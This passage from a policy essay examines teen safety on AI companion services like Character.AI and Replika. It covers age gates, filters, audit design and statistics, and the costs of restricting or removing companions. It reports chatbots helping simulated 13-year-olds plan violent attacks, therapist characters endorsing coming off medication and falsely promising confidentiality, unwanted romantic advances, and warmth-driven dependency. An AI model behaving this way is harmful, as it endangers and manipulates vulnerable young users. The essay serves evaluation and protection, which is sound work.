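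Estimating d requires information from outside the service. Before a ban takes effect, researchers could ask a group of teenagers which chatbots they use, then ask the same group again one month and six months later. A comparison group that never used the restricted service would show how much the teenagers' habits would have changed without the ban. Character.AI announced its ban almost four weeks in advance, which would have been enough time for a first survey.

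One company can do little about this leak except give teenagers a good reason to stay, such as interesting characters they are allowed to talk to. An industry-wide rule would reduce r, at least among the services that obey it.

### What the tests of Character.AI cover

Most of the evidence from accounts posing as minors predates the ban of 25 November 2025.

| Test | Date | Accounts | Extent | Before or after the ban |
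|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison Dupré | Early 2025 | Ages 14, 16 and 17, and an adult | Whether characters opened | Before |
| Common Sense Media | Published April 2025 | Teenagers | Text and voice chats | Before |
| ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative | Published September 2025 | Five, registered as 13 to 15 | 50 characters, about 50 hours | Before |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN | November–December 2025 | Posing as 13-year-old boys | 18 scenarios on ten chatbots | Period spans the ban |
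| Hengesbach and Winters | Published January 2026 | An adult | Five characters, one conversation each | Published after, but not a test of the ban |

The states relied on some of this work. According to Bot Mutiny, their notice mentions a Common Sense Media assessment that rated Character.AI an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the notice also quotes a promise of privacy that a therapist character made in Hengesbach and Winters' test.

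The fourth test in the table comes closest to checking the ban. The group that ran it, which has since changed the last word of its name to "Harm", also tested ChatGPT in October 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes the fourth test's scenarios, in which testers posing as 13-year-olds asked about school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Futurism reports that characters on Character.AI helped with 83.3% of requests about targets and weapons. Some of those chats may have taken place before the ban, so the figure doesn't show that the ban failed.

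No public test of Character.AI using accounts registered as belonging to minors appears to have taken place entirely after the ban. A basic test would require few resources. A tester could register accounts with several stated ages, check whether open-ended chat is blocked for them, and see what the remaining features allow.

### Running an audit

A good audit uses three kinds of account. An account with a declared age of 15 tests the labels, the characters and the filter. An account with a declared adult age, used the way a 15-year-old would use it, tests the age detector. An account used by an actual adult provides a comparison. If the vampire character opens for the adult but not for the declared minor, the age gate blocked the minor. If it opens for neither, the site may be down.

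Auditors also need to test both new accounts and accounts with a history. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, as Brinsa relates them, ChatGPT's parental alerts appeared only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Testers could discuss suicide on new accounts for up to an hour without triggering one. Auditors who used only new accounts might conclude that the alerts never work, but they might miss the gap in a child's first weeks if they used only old ones. Juneja and Lomidze's 40 introductory exchanges are a quick substitute for a history, though they can't reproduce months of attachment.

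Details make a test account realistic. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative gave each simulated child an age, hobbies and difficulties, based partly on real children's profiles and on advice from parents. Researchers stated the child's age within the first five minutes, so Character.AI had it from both the account and the chat. The company therefore can't reply that it had no way to know the child's age.

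The sample of characters should include the most popular ones, random ones from the rest of the catalogue, and newly written ones. Because a small share of characters receives most of the chats, the auditor has to weight the results by use. Suppose one of 300 conversations with popular characters fails (0.3%) and 15 of 300 with the other characters fail (5%). A simple average gives 2.7%. But if popular characters receive 80% of the chats, the failure rate across all chats is 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.3%.

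Conversations have to be long, because many failures appear only after the first reply. Half an hour to an hour, as in the child-account audit, is a reasonable minimum when testing for relational harm, and some conversations should continue on later days. The auditor should also save everything the service sends between chats. Hengesbach and Winters received emails that said a therapy character had sent them a message and linked back to the conversation. A filter that checks only replies in the chat might miss an email like that sent to a lonely teenager.

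The auditors should define failure before the first test, or they may adjust the definition to fit what they find. For an account with a declared age of 15, the definition might be: "A conversation fails if the character writes sexual content, encourages secrecy from parents, discourages seeking help, supports a dangerous plan or insists that it is human." Two people should judge each transcript separately, without knowing which kind of account produced it. If a model does the first reading, people should check a sample of both the conversations it passed and those it failed.

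A count of harmful replies gives the same total whether one character writes 40 in an hour or 40 characters write one each. The first case is serious, but it is a single problem, and counting failed conversations treats it as one.

The audit can be hard on the people who do it. Juneja and Lomidze's team held regular check-ins and let members rotate away from the most disturbing scenarios.

### How many tests are enough

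Suppose auditors hold 300 conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of conversations fail, about one audit of 300 conversations in 20 will find no failures (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%). By the usual 95% standard, 300 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A service with a million conversations a day could still have 10,000 failures daily.

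There is a shortcut for any audit with no failures:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

The auditors need about 3,000 conversations without a leak to rule out a leak rate above 0.1%. People can't easily hold that many, so a service would need simulated users for most of them and human testers for a smaller set.

The formula assumes independent tests, and tests on the same character usually aren't, because a character that passes once is likely to pass again. If m is the number of tests per character and ρ the correlation between them, the tests are worth only

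effective number = total tests ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ten conversations for each of 30 characters and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 tests give as much information as 300 ÷ 2.8, or about 107, independent tests. The highest plausible failure rate rises to 2.8%. An audit without failures can't reveal the correlation, so the auditors have to take it from earlier tests or, better, talk to 300 different characters once each. Repeated questions cause the same problem. The 120 ChatGPT tests used the same 30 questions on four accounts, so they give less information than 120 different questions would.

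Small audits can prove that a failure happens. Two of the five characters Hengesbach and Winters tested supported a plan to come off medication, which shows that therapist characters on the site could do so. Five characters are too few to estimate how often this happens. Even if they had been a random sample, two failures would be consistent with any true rate from about 5% to 85%.

Showing that a repair worked takes more tests than finding the leak. If 10% of conversations failed before a change and 5% fail after it, the service needs about 430 conversations in each round of testing for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The second round also has to use new conversations. If the service retests only the characters that failed the first time, some will pass by luck, and the repair will look better than it is.

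## Choosing a combination and counting its costs

An audit may find that a 15-year-old can still reach a harmful boyfriend character, or that a kind one gives her dangerous advice. The service then has to choose between more gating, more filtering and stricter rules on behaviour. Each also takes something away from users who were in no danger.

### Matching the measure to the harm

Three questions about a harm help to find a measure that reaches it:

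1. Would the reply be harmful whichever character wrote it? If so, the harm comes from particular content, and a filter can block it.
2. Would the reply be harmless from a different character? If so, the harm comes from the character's role, and the service can hide the character or change his card.
3. Could every reply be acceptable by itself and still do harm over months? If so, the harm comes from the relationship, and the service has to change how its characters behave or how much time users spend with them.

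If the answer to more than one question is yes for a given harm, that harm needs more than one measure. A better model helps in all three cases, so a service with a weak model should replace it first.

#### Sexual role-play with a minor

An explicit scene with a 15-year-old is unacceptable from any character, so a filter should block explicit scenes for every known minor. Roles such as a boyfriend make these scenes more likely, so hiding romantic characters from minors leaves the filter with fewer to catch.

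The gate alone would miss a lot. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied what teenagers wrote on Character.AI's official server on the chat app Discord. Many complained that characters started unwanted romances. One user's foster-father character kept trying to touch the 16-year-old the user was playing, and sibling characters behaved similarly. A reviewer would have no reason to label a father or brother as a romantic partner, so the filter has to catch unwanted advances as well as explicit scenes, and the service has to know which users are minors.

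#### Instructions for self-harm

A description of a self-harm method is equally dangerous whether the AI character giving it is a baker or a vampire, and it is dangerous for adults too. A filter should block such descriptions in everyone's chats, which requires no age check. Hiding gloomy characters such as the vampire would add little protection.

The user who asked for a method still needs a supportive reply and a crisis line. The filter also has to allow for fiction. Blake and colleagues quote one request to be able to describe scars and wounds in a story, which the filter can allow if its rule bans methods rather than injuries.

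#### A character posing as a therapist

When a character who says he is a licensed psychiatrist asks "How long have you felt like this?", he invites the user to rely on training he doesn't have, though the same question would be kind from a friend. The harm comes mainly from the role, so besides testing therapist characters in long conversations, the service should reject cards that claim a licence. A filter can help with false claims, such as a promise of confidentiality, because it can detect them whichever character makes them.

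Some characters labelled as therapists are closer to comforting toys. Teenagers on the Discord server had favourites such as a "moving therapist", for help with moving house. A service could keep that character but remove the job title. Ambrose also wants clear standards for AI services that offer licensed professional help, which would give serious providers a way to qualify.

#### Growing dependence on a friendly companion

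A companion who greets the girl warmly every evening may never write a reply that a filter should block, and his character card may only describe him as kind. If the service hides him, she can find another friendly character. The harm comes from the relationship, so the service has to change the behaviour that encourages that relationship.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. In this randomised trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same underlying model, but the researchers made it warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a vector in its activations. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user.

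People with a warm version were sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold one, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also rated their chatbot as more engaging, by 11 points at the first session but only 4 by the twentieth. The researchers treated wanting the chatbot more while liking it less as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, one more person did.

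The pattern comes from questionnaires and isn't a diagnosis, and teenagers may react differently. But participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the warmth itself caused the difference.

Users' attachment peaked at a warmth of about 0.5 on a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), so making a very warm companion only moderately warm might increase attachment. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, so New York's limits on memory may do less to prevent dependence than its ban on simulated feelings.

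### What two layers leave

A service that uses both a gate and a filter may want to know how much harm gets past both. Suppose the gate leaves 10% of harmful exposure and the filter misses 40% of harmful replies. These figures, and all the others in this part, are invented. If the failures are independent, the harm remaining is

0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4%

Without that assumption, the formula is

harm remaining = share that passes the gate × share of those replies that the filter misses

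The filter's miss rate on harmful replies that pass the gate can differ greatly from its miss rate on all harmful replies. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful replies, the gate would let through 100 and the filter alone would miss 400. The number that get past both depends on how many of those 400 are among the 100.

| What passes the gate | Missed by the filter, out of 100 | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
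| Mostly explicit scenes from mislabelled characters | 10 | 1% |
| A typical mixture | 40 | 4% |
| Mostly harm from gentle characters | 80 | 8% |
| Only harm that the filter can't recognise | 100 | 10% |

Gates and filters may fail in the same cases because they often check for similar signs. A gate hides characters whose cards are cruel, sexual or criminal, and an ordinary filter blocks replies with the same qualities. A gentle friend who praises a girl for skipping meals passes both. Nearly all of Replika's harmful replies in Juneja and Lomidze's tests were supportive. Even the guard model that Liao and colleagues trained on companions' failures was weak at detecting manipulation and disregard.

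A mistake about age can also disable both layers. Suppose minors with adult accounts make up 8 of the 10 percentage points that the gate lets through, and the service filters only for known minors. All 8 points get through, along with 40% of the other 2, for a total of 8.8%. If the service blocked the same content for everyone, the total could fall back to 4%.

A service can measure the overlap directly by sampling replies on accounts that the gate treats as minors'. Reviewers check both the replies the filter blocked and those it let through, then work out what share of the harmful replies the filter missed. If that share is much higher than in the developer's tests, a stricter gate of the same kind won't help much. A measure that fails for different reasons, such as counting signals over several weeks, would help more.

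### What teenagers lose

The harm a restriction prevents has to be weighed against what teenagers get from characters, which Blake and colleagues also describe in detail. They observed the Discord server for eight months and analysed 4,172 posts in which users introduced themselves. Half the users gave an age from 13 to 17, and a third gave no age. Of the 2,110 who said they were under 18, 59% had created at least one character. They also analysed 148 posts by minors about their characters, complaints and wishes.

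Many of these teenagers used the site to write. One developed a three-book story about a half-human cursed spirit. Others took ideas from their chats to Wattpad, a site for amateur fiction, or said that the characters had improved their writing. They often changed favourites with whatever show they were watching, rather than keeping one companion.

Some of this play was dark. A 14-year-old created "fake friends", a trio who leave the user out. Other users wrote toxic best friends and tragic plots because they wanted a good cry. A mature label would hide many such characters, since a character's card can't show whether a girl's tragic story reflects her own life. Filters also interfered, sometimes flagging a punch or a dragon attacking a village.

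The study covered some of the site's most enthusiastic users, had no comparison group and didn't test anyone's writing, so it can't show how common the benefits are or whether a notebook would have worked as well. But it does show what a ban on open-ended chat removes, because a teenager given a story with fixed choices no longer writes half of the dialogue. The researchers write in *How do teens really use AI companions* (The Week, 2026) that Character.AI's ban stopped creative experiments along with the harm it was aimed at.

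Restricting access also takes support away from teenagers. On the server they described "comfort bots" for break-ups, period pain and exam nerves, and one user's character had advised talking to a friend at school. Common Sense Media, which wants under-18s kept off Character.AI, accepts that the platform can be a safe place for them to raise subjects they aren't ready to discuss with people they know. In a 2025 survey cited by the newsletter After Babel, nearly a third of American teenagers said talking to an AI was at least as satisfying as talking to a person.

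But people can be satisfied with a character without benefiting from it. The adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt a little better just after talking to a warm version, but four weeks of use brought no measurable gain in mental health. Drexel University (2026) summarises a study in which teenagers worried that their attachments to companions were becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline. *I am here for you*, a December 2025 study of adolescents, found that a relational style of chatbot appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. These are the teenagers a restriction is most meant to protect, and they may also lose the most from it.

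### When a familiar character disappears

If a service hides a vampire character from teenagers, those who have never talked to him lose little, but one who has talked to him every night for a year may grieve.

In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika in February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning, so companions that had flirted with users the day before began asking to change the subject.

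*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, and 40 linked the sadness to the total loss of the companion. In March the company restored the old version for people who had joined before February. The change was prompted by concern for children, but it also affected adults because the company applied it to everyone.

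The same researchers then ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Those who imagined an update that made their companion cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average. The average was 39 when the imagined scenario also let them return to the old version. People may react differently to a real loss, but the comparison suggests that this option helps.

The newer *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers many more cases, with 30 changes that interrupted people's relationships with AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of them, it analyses 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. It uses unrelated forums, including one about films, to separate the effect from general trends.

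After an average change, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These are relative increases, so if 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.11% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is also uncertain enough to be consistent with no increase.

The kind of change mattered more. The researchers separated changes that removed something the relationship depended on from those that only made the product worse or less convenient. Relative to the level before the change, the odds of suicidal expression were 46% higher after the first kind than after the second. The first kind included all five cases in which a service kept the character but narrowed the topics he could discuss. Behaviour rules and strict filters can therefore cause the same sort of loss as hiding a character.

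Support during the change also seemed to help. When the company offered none, the odds of expressing loneliness were 49% higher than when it offered some, such as a way to save old chats. Only eight of the 30 changes came with any support. The extra loneliness faded over the following days. These findings are limited because software classified the posts, the most upset users may post the most, and the researchers counted most partial changes only if they had caused a visible backlash. The figures also describe online communities, so they can't be used to estimate an individual teenager's risk.

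Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts from five Reddit communities and found more closure among users who had ended the relationship themselves. Users who believed that a change was reversible often got stuck trying to repair their companion. People in the experiment had a real way back, so the two findings don't conflict. A service should offer a way back if it can, and otherwise make clear that the change is final.

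Some of the posts were about Character.AI's ban on minors, which several users called "absolute hell". A bioethics professor at Berkeley had warned that the ban might put some children at risk of self-harm and had asked California to issue a public announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

The easiest way to reduce these losses is to hide each new character from minors until it passes a check, so that no teenager has grown attached to a character that fails. If a service opens every character first and labels them later, each correction ends somebody's relationship with a character. For characters that teenagers already know, the service can announce when access will end, shorten the daily limit in steps, and let users save their stories and say goodbye. It should also give users a way to reach a person for support before access ends, because some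 may be in crisis.

Services need the same plan for their own closure. In October, the company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the whole platform if it found no suitable buyer, and linked to support resources. Adults faced losing every character at once, though the pending sale makes that less likely.

### Bans, safer design or parental choice

People who agree about most of this evidence still disagree about policy. Common Sense Media wants nobody under 18 to use social AI companions. Its reviewers had some good experiences on Character.AI but none that was purely beneficial, and they argue that teenagers are more impulsive and more likely to test limits than adults. After Babel argues that children should be the last people to try out automated emotional connection on. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted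 less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. A ban also addresses dependence, which labels and ordinary filters miss.

But a ban removes creative play like the three-book story along with the possessive boyfriend, and it hurts teenagers who are already attached to a character. Supporters can answer that this second harm is temporary, because next year's 13-year-olds will have no companion to lose. Their answer on creative play, that teenagers can write with a general assistant instead, is weaker, because the switch protects teenagers only if the assistant is safer than the characters were.

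Another group would make chatbots safer for everyone. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, favours rules about design features over rules about content, with protective defaults that users can change. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this needn't drive users away, since people came to like the colder versions more over time. Safer design would also protect the lonely 30-year-old and the girl whose account says she is 21.

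But adults may want the warmth, and Replika's users showed how much they can resent losing it. A service could make the safer version the default and let adults change it, but it would then still need an age check. It would have to decide which protections nobody can switch off, such as the block on self-harm instructions, and check ages only for the rest.

Ambrose would leave more to parents. A parent can allow the baker character and block the vampire character, which a law can't do. Parents could also set time limits and switch off notifications and rewards, so parental controls are one of the few tools that directly affect a child's relationship with a character.

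Parents can only manage what they know about. Common Sense Media describes an 11-year-old girl whose parents say she had encountered sexualised chats on Character.AI from about the age of nine without their knowledge. Ambrose's device setting partly addresses this because it works without a parent watching, but a parent has to switch it on first. Some of the other safeguards, such as those for conversations about suicide, wouldn't depend on parents.

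The choice between a ban and safer design depends largely on whether a less affectionate companion would still harm teenagers. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so their trial is more direct evidence for making companions less warm than for removing them. It can't settle the question for teenagers because every participant was an adult. A similar trial with teenagers could, but the researchers would first have to justify giving some of them a version they expect to be harmful.
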